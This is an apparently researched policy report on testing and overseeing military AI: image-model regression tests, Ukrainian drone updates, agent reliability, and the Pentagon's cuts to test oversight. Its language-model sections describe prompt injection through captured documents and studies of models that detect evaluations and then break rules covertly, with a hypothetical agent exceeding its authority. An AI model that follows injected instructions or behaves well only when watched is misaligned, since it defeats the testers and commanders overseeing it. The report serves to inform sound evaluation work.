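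*Regression testing* applies the same idea more widely. Testers keep a fixed set of cases, run every new version on it and look for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model correctly classifies 440 of 500 desert images, 340 of 400 forest images and 80 of 100 snow images. The retrained model gets 470, 370 and 55. The total rises from 860 to 895, but accuracy in snow falls from 80% to 55%. Training on new examples can cause this by overwriting what the model learned from old ones.

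Testers should add failures from the field to the set so that they notice if a later version repeats them. They also need fresh cases, for the same reason that the independent test dataset has to grow. The Ukrainian team that began with roadside cameras now keeps a validation dataset separate from its training data. CSIS explains that the validation dataset includes examples of a particular Russian tank in different colors, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

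Computers can run these checks within hours, and Manual 5000.101 tells testers to automate them as far as possible. CDAO recommends building them into the software that developers use to train and release models, and using the results to decide which data to collect and label next. Changes to a physical system still need trials with people. According to Janes, soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division tested the first version of the Bumblebee in North Carolina, and the company used their feedback to upgrade the software and hardware. The US Army then tested the new version against small drones in Georgia, with soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment. Using different troops may show whether the system works for more than one unit, but makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement came from the upgrades.

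Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the current process is too slow for war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he says updates may come in "hours and days, not months and years". He suggests training people to test AI within combat units, since not every update can go back to a central facility. Unit testers could run a regression suite and try an update on nearby vehicles. But they would be poorly placed to judge a major change, which may also need a new senior review. Comrades who want the update that night would also put pressure on them.

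### How quickly Ukraine updates its models

Ukraine has more recent experience of this than the United States. Most of its frontline AI does narrow jobs. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) lists guidance in the last part of a flight, route correction and target tracking, with people keeping control of lethal decisions. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. *Smart weapons* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use for strikes, and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones.

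Public accounts describe frequent model updates but don't give a regular interval for camera-guided drones. CSIS reported in March 2025 that engineers often retrain target-recognition models on new combat data to keep up with decoys and camouflage. They favor small models, which run on cheap chips and are quicker to retrain.

When a new type of weapon appears, the team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model. It then updates all the stations remotely. Updating a camera-guided drone could take more or less time, depending on how often its developers can film the new target. Some drones can also be updated remotely. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* lists remote updates among the features of The Fourth Law's guidance module. Hardware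 changes take longer. Fitting another company's targeting kit to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month, according to CSIS.

Fast retraining depends on a steady supply of data. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in 2026 that Ukraine was adding more than five terabytes of combat footage a day to a collection it had opened to allies. The defense ministry also keeps expanding a separate set of 5 million labeled frames. People still have to use this data to improve the models. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that people generally need to modify and train drones' machine learning models for new or complex environments.

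The ministry says that its software detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in its video streams. Calculating that figure requires a count of all the equipment shown, but vehicles that both the software and the people checking it overlooked would not count as misses. Testing the software each month on the same footage, and reporting results for new footage separately, would better show whether the updates are working.

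### Is combat the best test?

In combat, unlike in any other test, nobody has to guess what the enemy will do. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times and used what they learned to develop a drone that resists jamming. Testing the X2 more thoroughly against its original requirements would probably not have helped, because the requirements were the problem. Trent Emeneker, who manages an American drone program, calls Ukraine's cycles of feedback and improvement "incredibly fast" in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift*.

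Delaying a system for more tests can also lead to deaths. Ukrainian sources told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures do not come from a controlled trial, and highly skilled operators typically succeed 30–50% of the time without the technology. A large improvement still seems likely, and soldiers would have to fight without it during a six-month wait for a more thorough test.

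The objection to combat testing is that soldiers and civilians are harmed by mistakes that engineers could have found on a range. Shanahan warns that rushing AI into service to keep up with China would mean discovering its faults on the battlefield. Soldiers may accept that risk to get a better weapon, but civilians near the target don't get to choose.

Combat is also a poor way to learn about harm to civilians, because it is often unknown or contested whether the people harmed were civilians. In the disputed 2019 raid in Syria, for example, a monitor that relied on the US military's records would not have counted Maven's detection as a mistake.

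The argument for combat testing is much stronger for software that steers a drone to a target chosen by a person than for software that chooses the target. A steering failure usually just wastes the drone, although a tracker that jumps from a tank to a passing car can still kill the wrong people. When target selection fails, the weapon may attack someone nobody intended to harm, and its users may never find out.

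Ukraine and its suppliers also test systems away from the front. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a secure platform where companies can test models on combat data without sending the models to the front. WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law's team try out different attack scenarios to improve its system. In 2024, the American company Shield AI first flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers at once on a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometers into contested territory, where it located an air defense battery for a rocket strike.

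Trials like these can reveal simple faults where they do little harm. The Kyiv Independent reported that in another trial, a V-BAT photographed a civilian car serving as a practice target and sent the pictures to a small attack drone. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course. This was an inconvenience on a training field but could have been a disaster near a village.

After such trials, a military can limit the remaining risk by giving an update to a few units first. If it assigns the old and new versions to drones at random, it also gets a fair comparison, which combat rarely provides. But if the old version is right 90% of the time and the new one only 80%, the military would need about 157 confirmed results from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare mistakes that kill civilians would take far longer to show up, so testers have to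 look for them before the update leaves the range.

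## Testing language models and AI agents for military use

The testing methods described so far suit a model that takes in a picture and gives one answer. A language model writes a reply to almost anything a user types. An *AI agent* is usually a language model that can also take a series of steps toward a goal, such as searching databases, running software and sending messages.

Language models have already helped select targets in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude, used through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, helped generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

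The Department of Defense expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning from Manual 5000.101, which contains its main rules for operational tests of AI. It promises to update the manual when test procedures for them mature. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new text, images or other content. In reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train language models, software learns by trial and error from rewards. The department nevertheless tells testers in the manual to plan for "hallucinations", defined as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

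There is no public sign that the Pentagon has amended the exclusion. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records no amendment, but this is weak evidence because the log doesn't list the manual. DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to re-examine and overhaul its test policies, guidance and manuals. Until it does, program managers have a general duty to test the systems they buy, but no detailed operational test procedures for generative AI.

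CDAO published advice on generative AI two days after the manual took effect. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced assessments for each stage of a generative AI project, with 33 tools added to an earlier toolkit for AI in general. One guide helps a team decide whether it needs generative AI, which is useful for an office that only wants to look up part numbers. However, the toolkit is meant for project leaders and does not replace an independent operational test.

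The standard test methods that the White House ordered in June 2026 may also exist by now, since they were due for review by October 3. The order allows classified versions, so outsiders may not see all of them.

### Why image-model tests fit badly

Suppose a brigade's supply officer asks an agent to get fuel to a battalion by dawn. The agent reads recent messages, checks stocks, finds trucks, chooses a route and drafts the orders.

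Testers could list the conditions to combine in tests of the launcher-hunting munition, but nobody can make such a list for the supply officer's requests. The officer might write in abbreviations, paste in three pages of contradictory messages, or ask for a new plan because a bridge has just collapsed.

A planning task also has no single right answer. Two good plans can use different roads, and a plan that closely resembles an expert's can fail because it sends a truck that is under repair. Testers can check some requirements automatically, such as whether there is enough fuel and the roads are open. They need experienced officers to judge whether the plan takes sensible risks, and those officers may disagree.

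Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good plan one time and a bad one the next. If a model gets a certain request wrong 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five trials will show no error. Testers therefore have to repeat requests as well as vary them.

An agent's behavior can change even if nobody retrains the model, because it also depends on the tools, data access and standing instructions (called a system prompt) that its developer provides. Adding "keep answers short" to the instructions might make the supply agent stop mentioning that its stock figures are two days old. If the agent is allowed to send orders instead of only drafting them, drivers may act on a mistake that an officer could otherwise have corrected. A test result therefore applies to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested.

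A company that runs a model on its own computers could also replace it without users noticing. The White House requires national security agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying AI systems that troops depend on unless the government knows about the change and approves it. This requirement helps testers only if someone defines "materially" and reruns the tests after each material change.

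An opponent can attack an agent through the text it reads. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message, hoping the agent will treat them as orders from its user. A captured document might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to leave a certain road out of its summary. This is a form of evasion, like painting a pattern on a tank, but the attacker needs only words and can try thousands of versions.

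### Why 99% per step is not enough

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, an agent completes $n$ steps with probability $r^n$. At 99% reliability per step,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

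Real agents can do better because they can notice and correct some errors. If the agent corrected four out of five errors before they did harm, its effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% per step, and it would complete about 82% of the long tasks. But it can't take back an order that a driver has already followed.

Errors also tend to come in groups. If the agent misreads the battalion's location at the start, the route, the timing and the choice of trucks may all be wrong. Suppose 95% of its 100-step tasks contain no errors and the other 5% contain 20 errors each. Reliability is still 99% per step, but the agent now completes 95% of its tasks instead of 37%.

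Testing steps separately therefore can't show how often an agent will finish the job. Testers have to run whole tasks, which takes longer and gives them fewer results. To show with 95% confidence that the agent completes more than 90% of tasks of a given kind, they would need 29 independent runs without a failure. They should also record the steps, because an agent can reach a good plan by luck after misreading a message.

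### Task suites written by users

A task suite is a fixed set of jobs with rules for scoring the results. For the supply agent, officers might write 300 problems based on past exercises. They could make 30 of these unsolvable, to check whether the agent reports that no plan will work or proposes one that relies on a fuel depot that doesn't exist.

The Pentagon wants shared software for running such suites. In March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the office of the director of national intelligence asked companies for proposals under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop, they want tests that work with any company's AI on classified and unclassified networks, including networks with no outside connection. The software should also simulate poor communications and automatically attack the AI with hostile prompts. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek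 Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that the software should support agent testing and continuous monitoring.

The request also calls for benchmarks that are hard to game, since the questions in public benchmarks can easily end up in a model's training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making defense-specific benchmarks a formal part of Pentagon testing. But Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon still relies on benchmarks supplied by the companies whose models it is buying.

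A general benchmark may not predict performance on a military task even if nobody has gamed it. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up. On short factual questions, the rate ranged from about 27% to 85%, depending on the model. These results were published in 2025, so they may not hold for current models. They would also be a poor guide to the supply agent's accuracy, because the agent has to copy figures correctly from a stock database instead of recalling facts from training.

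### Eight hundred findings from a medical red team

Red-teamers look for failures. In January 2025, CDAO announced the results of a trial run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts from military medicine tested three well-known language models. They tested the models for two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported more than 800 findings of potential weaknesses or bias.

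Using clinicians was a good choice, because a software engineer might not notice that a summary had left out a dangerous drug interaction. But the count of 800 findings is not an error rate, because the participants were looking for trouble, several of them may have found the same weakness, and a larger group would probably have reported more. The results can help developers write new test cases and decide what to fix. To estimate how often a summary would harm a patient, testers would need clinicians to check summaries of a random sample of real notes against the originals.

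### AI against staff officers

The US Air Force has compared people and software on battle-management problems in a series of experiments called DASH. The software suggested responses, such as which aircraft and weapons to use against a target. It didn't have to be a language model, but the same kind of experiment could test one. After the second experiment, in 2025, the Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it, with about the same error rate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems.

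The 6,000 solutions were not independent trials, because a tool that misunderstood a problem could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of them. Even if a tool had solved all 20 problems, testers could have concluded with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on similar problems was below about 14%. Speed was easier to measure than quality. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, told reporters in September 2025 that the software's plans weren't always viable. For example, a plan can look reasonable but depend on an infrared sensor that can't see through the day's clouds.

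In the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people, who typically took about 19 minutes. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores makes it look better than it is, as it did for the luckiest of 20 model versions in the earlier example, though this probably does not explain all of such a large gap. A fairer test would give the winning tool and a strong staff team a new set of problems, then have officers grade the plans without knowing which ones came from the tool.

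If people and AI will work together, testers also need to measure how they perform as a team, as well as comparing them separately. This is why the MYSTIC DEPOT request covers human-AI teams, as Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports. Suppose officers produce workable plans 70% of the time, an agent does so 90% of the time, and the two together manage 80%. The agent has improved the officers' results, but the officers are also rejecting good plans or adding mistakes, so training them better might help more than improving the model.

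Agents meant for combat will need this kind of test most. The Pentagon's Agent Network project is developing agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes plans to embed them in command systems such as Maven. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon says the project will undergo rigorous testing and operational evaluation. The first demonstrations of this and six other priority projects were due in July 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

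### What testers can do in 30 days

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that troops can have the latest models within 30 days of public release. It made the ability to deploy them that quickly a main criterion for buying models, and listed testing among the possible "blockers" to faster fielding. The order does not explicitly require the military to field every new model within 30 days, or to do a minimum amount of testing first.

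The president's June memorandum gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing processes so that they can adopt new models rapidly. Kane and Chaudhry write that it imposed a one-month deadline, but the published text contains none.

A month is enough for some useful tests if testers prepare before the model comes out. They could divide the time like this:

| Time | Work | What remains uncertain |
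|---|---|---|
| Before release | Write the tasks and scoring rules; measure the current model and staff officers | How the new model behaves |
| Days 1–3 | Run the automated tasks repeatedly on the old and new models | Quality that a computer can't score |
| Days 4–14 | Attack the new model with hostile prompts and documents | Attacks that the team didn't think of |
| Days 8–21 | Have officers grade plans and try the model in small exercises | Rare errors and the effects of long use |
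| Days 22–30 | Change instructions and permissions, rerun the tests, and decide on permitted uses | Performance in a real operation |

The grading takes a lot of skilled work. If the old and new models each answer 300 tasks, and two officers each spend 20 minutes on every answer, the grading takes 400 hours. Ten officers could finish it in a week. If the measured success rate rose from 80% to 85%, the true change could plausibly range from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 11.

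The workload grows with the number of suppliers. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, the Pentagon went from one authorized supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each released a major model every three months, testers would have to run 32 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took 30 days, two or three would be under way at any time, and the ten officers would spend 32 weeks a year grading.

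Thirty days is too short to measure most rare errors. To show that a dangerous mistake happens less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 independent tasks without one. A computer can run that many in a few days if it can recognize the mistake, such as a miscopied map coordinate. If officers have to check each result and spend 20 minutes per task, the same test would take 1,000 hours.

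As with Ukraine's drones, a long evaluation can leave troops with worse technology while they wait. Kane and Chaudhry reply that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then stop using it.

The right amount of testing depends on the use. After a month, a new model might be ready to draft training schedules, but not to recommend targets. Before a model can run on a government network, officials have to certify that it won't endanger the network's security, which can take 12 to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry suggest letting models start with provisional security approval, while keeping a separate, independent test of whether they work. They would also repeat the 2024 comparison between Maven and human analysts, using classified data, for each new version. Provisional approval seems a better way to save time than shortening the only test of whether a model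 picks the right targets.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and then behave differently. Clues can include a story that is too neat, obviously invented names, or a password left where it is too easy to find.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

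A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research studied this in models they had trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested. When the researchers edited that reasoning to remove the suspicion of a test, covert actions became more common, so the models may have improved partly because they recognized the test.

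Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. In February 2026, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results would provide little evidence about the model's alignment without much more work.

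A simple calculation shows how this affects military tests. Let $p_r$ be the rate of some forbidden action when the model treats a situation as real, and $p_t$ the rate when it treats the situation as a test. Let $a$ be the share of test cases that it treats as tests, and $b$ the share of field cases that it mistakes for tests. If the cases are otherwise alike,

$$R_{\text{field}} - R_{\text{test}} = (a-b)(p_r-p_t).$$

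Suppose the supply agent exceeds its authority in 5% of situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognizes 90% of the tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, while the rate in the field will be 4.5%.

This is a distribution shift in which the signs of a test are part of the input. It is harder to deal with than snow, because testers can photograph snow but may not know which detail revealed the test. The published evidence mostly concerns misbehavior such as deception and rule-breaking, and it gives little reason to expect a model to add up fuel stocks less accurately in war than in a test.

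Military exercises can make the problem worse. Armed forces often repeat the word "EXERCISE" in exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. An agent that reads the messages will see the word too. Removing the word would make the test more realistic for the agent, but someone might act on an exercise order that reached a live network.

Testers can avoid some of these clues by running a new model alongside the old one. The new model receives the same real messages and drafts plans that nobody acts on. This works well for a single answer but less well for a long task, because once the new model chooses a different action, the real messages still describe the results of what the old model did. Testers then have to invent replies, and the new model may notice that they aren't real.

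## Whether the testing rules are enforced: staffing, waivers and audits

A program office can write a thorough test plan and then drop much of it when the schedule slips. The American rules rely on someone outside the program to notice. DOT&E does this for the most expensive weapons, and CDAO does it for AI policy across the department. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut DOT&E's staff, moved CDAO lower in the hierarchy, and created a board that can waive some of the testing rules.

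### What DOT&E's independence rests on

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nominee (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). By law, the director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress and can see the services' test records, so a general in charge of a program can't withhold bad results or rewrite the director's conclusions.

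The director can reject a test plan but can't cancel a weapon, and after the test can only report what happened. Officials may read that a weapon performed badly and buy it anyway. The report still matters because Congress controls the money and because publicly reported faults are embarrassing.

According to the letter, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026. The members of Congress argue that this defeats the purpose of the law, which requires an unclassified version whenever the annual report is classified or restricted. The passage they quote requires DOT&E to submit that version to Congress, not to post it online, so the removal may be legal, but it makes the findings harder for people outside Congress to use.

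DOT&E's oversight list determines which programs get this outside scrutiny. The law covers major defense acquisition programs, which it defines mainly by cost, and the director can add others. If a program is not on the list, its service still has to test it, but DOT&E doesn't have to approve the test plan or report on the results.

Cost is a poor guide to how risky an AI system is. Retraining the model in the launcher-hunting munition might cost less than a truck but could change what the munition attacks. The legal limit on full-rate production also suits aircraft better than software, which a program office can copy to a thousand computers in an afternoon. For many AI systems, outside scrutiny therefore depends on whether the director chooses to add them to the list and has the staff to examine them.

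### Counting the lost posts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. The order does not specify whether that person counts toward the 30. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts the senior leader separately, for a total of 46.

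Estimates of the cut range from about half to about three quarters because they start from different staff counts. Military Times reported that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. The congressional auditor GAO counted 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

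| What is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts (GAO) | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilians (Military Times) | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Civilians and military personnel (Military Times) | 94 | 45 | 52% |

GAO's figures are the better guide to the civilian cut because GAO examined the staffing data and judged them reliable. The "half" in early headlines is based on the lower count of 94 and includes military personnel, whose number was due to rise from 12 to 15.

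Hegseth also ended all contractor support within seven days, though DOT&E could ask for some of it back after 60 days. The memo put the total savings at more than $300 million a year. That would be over $3 million for each of the 96 lost civilian posts, so most of the savings must come from contractors and other spending.

The contractors included the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When its work stopped, DOT&E's staff lost access to the central data store for about two months. Without the data, an overseer can't check a service's conclusions or compare a retrained model with earlier versions.

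### Oversight since the cuts

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the cuts had limited how many programs DOT&E could oversee and how closely it could examine them. The office's action officers, who each assess particular weapons, told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. According to Breaking Defense, the fields with gaps included electronic warfare. That field includes jamming, a main threat to drones in Ukraine.

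DOT&E also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programs to 173 according to the letter, which cites GAO. Breaking Defense gave 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's summary compares the reduced staff with a list of 173, which fits the letter's version. DOT&E removed some programs because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

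The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Before the cuts, DOT&E had about 2.5 programs for each filled civilian post. It now has about 5.8 for each of its 30 posts:

$$\frac{265}{106} = 2.5, \qquad \frac{173}{30} \approx 5.8.$$

To return to the old ratio with 30 civilians, DOT&E would have to cut the list to 75 programs. These figures understate the change in one respect, because they leave out the contractors. They also count all programs equally, although a fighter jet takes far more work than a radio.

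GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, and DOT&E created a technical director's post and a group for space and strategic weapons. But the reorganization also removed the senior civilian deputies. According to GAO's report, as quoted in the letter, they had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. A mid-level analyst may find it harder than a deputy would to tell an admiral that a test was inadequate.

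The action officers warned GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in a larger office. Their warning is a prediction, and GAO's summary doesn't identify a weapon that reached troops with an undocumented shortfall because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find, since the cuts removed the people who might have recorded the problem.

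Former officials were less alarmed when Hegseth announced the cuts. *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports their view that the quality of DOT&E's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not. That is plausible for faults that a service's own testers look for, but less reassuring for distribution shift, where outsiders help most by asking why a test omitted a condition such as snow.

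### Fast programs with little outside scrutiny

The U.S. military buys many newer weapons through a route called the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to produce a prototype or field a system within five years. By February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on DOT&E's list, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of them. Action officers told GAO that the services might be choosing this route to avoid some operational tests, but did not show that any service had done so.

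The middle-tier route is meant for technology that is nearly ready, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Those programs probably need more outside scrutiny than a weapon built from proven parts, and the current arrangement doesn't guarantee them any. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programs in some form.

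Congress tried to protect the office's budget in the fiscal 2026 defense law, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The members of Congress who signed the letter believe the Pentagon is violating this requirement. How much is enough is open to argument, and DOT&E was still analyzing its own workload in June 2026.

### Who is left to check the AI?

GAO's June summary doesn't show how many of DOT&E's AI specialists lost their jobs, because it doesn't count them separately. The figures are clearer for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose duties include assessment, testing and monitoring. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for this work, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026, only three were filled, and CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely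 to fill the rest during a restructuring.

CDAO has moved down the hierarchy. It reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and now comes under the research and engineering chief, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The change could bring CDAO closer to the engineers whose work it advises on, but a dispute between them now goes first to the official in charge of both.

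A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit that CDAO released in December 2024. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight structure and had trouble learning how others had done it. The council is meeting again but has no charter, so it is not required to keep meeting.

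### Ten AI projects compared with the guidance

For the same October report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five armed services under the Pentagon, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO updated its descriptions of the projects until March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

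GAO compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 memo, on matters such as oversight, requirements and trust in the system. Every project surveyed had taken at least one step toward proper oversight, and nine had set up an oversight body or started to. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

The answers on requirements and monitoring were worse. Four officials said none of their project's requirements matched the principles. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, while the other seven said someone would.

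Testers mostly test what the requirements specify. If the requirements for a target detector don't mention reliability in unfamiliar terrain, the detector can pass every test of its specification without anyone measuring that reliability. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends turning broad principles into measurable performance. Testers can't measure whether a system is "equitable", for example, until someone decides which groups or conditions to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

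Officials gave practical reasons for the gaps. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that they told GAO they needed more access to people who understood the guidance. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models. The last two problems are serious for testing because classified networks hold much of the realistic data and testers have to compare their own images with the developer's.

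Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles come from a memo and are not binding rules, and that some of the projects were at an early stage. The four officials may therefore not have been breaking any rule. But Manual 5000.101 was already in force, and it requires a monitoring plan for the AI-enabled systems it covers. An official who doesn't know about monitoring in the first month of a project may not have reached that question yet, but it would be alarming if the official still didn't know just before fielding.

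Ten projects can't show how common these problems are. GAO did not draw them at random, and says the results don't represent the department as a whole. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Nobody has a complete list of the Pentagon's AI projects. CDAO officials counted 378 in February 2026 but thought the real number was higher. CNAS warns of "hidden AI", meaning AI components that buyers and testers don't know are in a system. It recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose these components. It also advises the Pentagon to identify risky systems by their technical characteristics, because a supplier or program office may not report them.

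GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by October 22. A broader plan for putting the principles into practice was also behind schedule. In April 2026, four years after the Pentagon issued the plan, 29 of its 64 tasks were unfinished.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

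The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists testing among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding, so the board's power extends to testing rules. The urgent-need waiver in Directive 3000.09 is narrower and applies only to the senior reviews of autonomous weapons.

The board's reach depends on where a requirement comes from, and not on how important it is.

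| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major weapon before full-rate production | Statute | No |
| DOT&E's approval of the test plan and report to Congress | Statute | No |
| Independent test dataset that the developer has not seen | Manual 5000.101 | Yes |
| Monitoring plan and criteria for retesting | Manual 5000.101 | Yes, although Directive 3000.09 separately requires monitoring of weapons |
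| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, because the directive gives the waiver decision to the deputy secretary |

So the law requires major weapons to be tested, but most of the rules that make the test a good one for AI come from Pentagon policy. Suppose the board excused the launcher-hunting munition from using an independent test dataset. If the munition were a major program, the Army would still have to run an operational test, but it could hold it in the same desert that appears in the training images.

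If the munition is on DOT&E's list, the director can still refuse to approve a test plan that looks inadequate, with or without the manual. This safeguard depends on someone at DOT&E reading the plan and knowing enough about machine learning to see the problem. Systems that are not on the list don't need the director's approval.

A board of this kind can be useful. Some Pentagon rules duplicate one another, and a program manager may wait months for an office to approve an exception that everyone considers sensible. Waiving a duplicate security check does little harm. The board could limit the damage from its other waivers by recording what evidence each one leaves out and sending that record to the units that will use the system.

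Congress can stop the board from waiving a rule by making it law. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law. Congress would need to do the same for the independent test dataset, unless it is content to let the Pentagon decide case by case whether to require it.

### Speed against independent testing

Hegseth argued in a January speech at SpaceX that, in a military AI race, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO found in its July assessment that the Pentagon's major programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, which is far too long for a model that will be out of date in months. The reports from Ukraine also suggest that soldiers can lose many drones, and the missions that depend on them, while they wait for better guidance.

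The evidence that independent oversight causes the delay is much weaker. GAO blames optimistic schedules, immature technology and rigid requirements. The internal review Hegseth cited might contain better evidence, but according to the letter, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to support the cuts as of May 2026. Programs do report that problems found in testing contribute to delays, but those problems already existed, and troops would have found them if testing had not.

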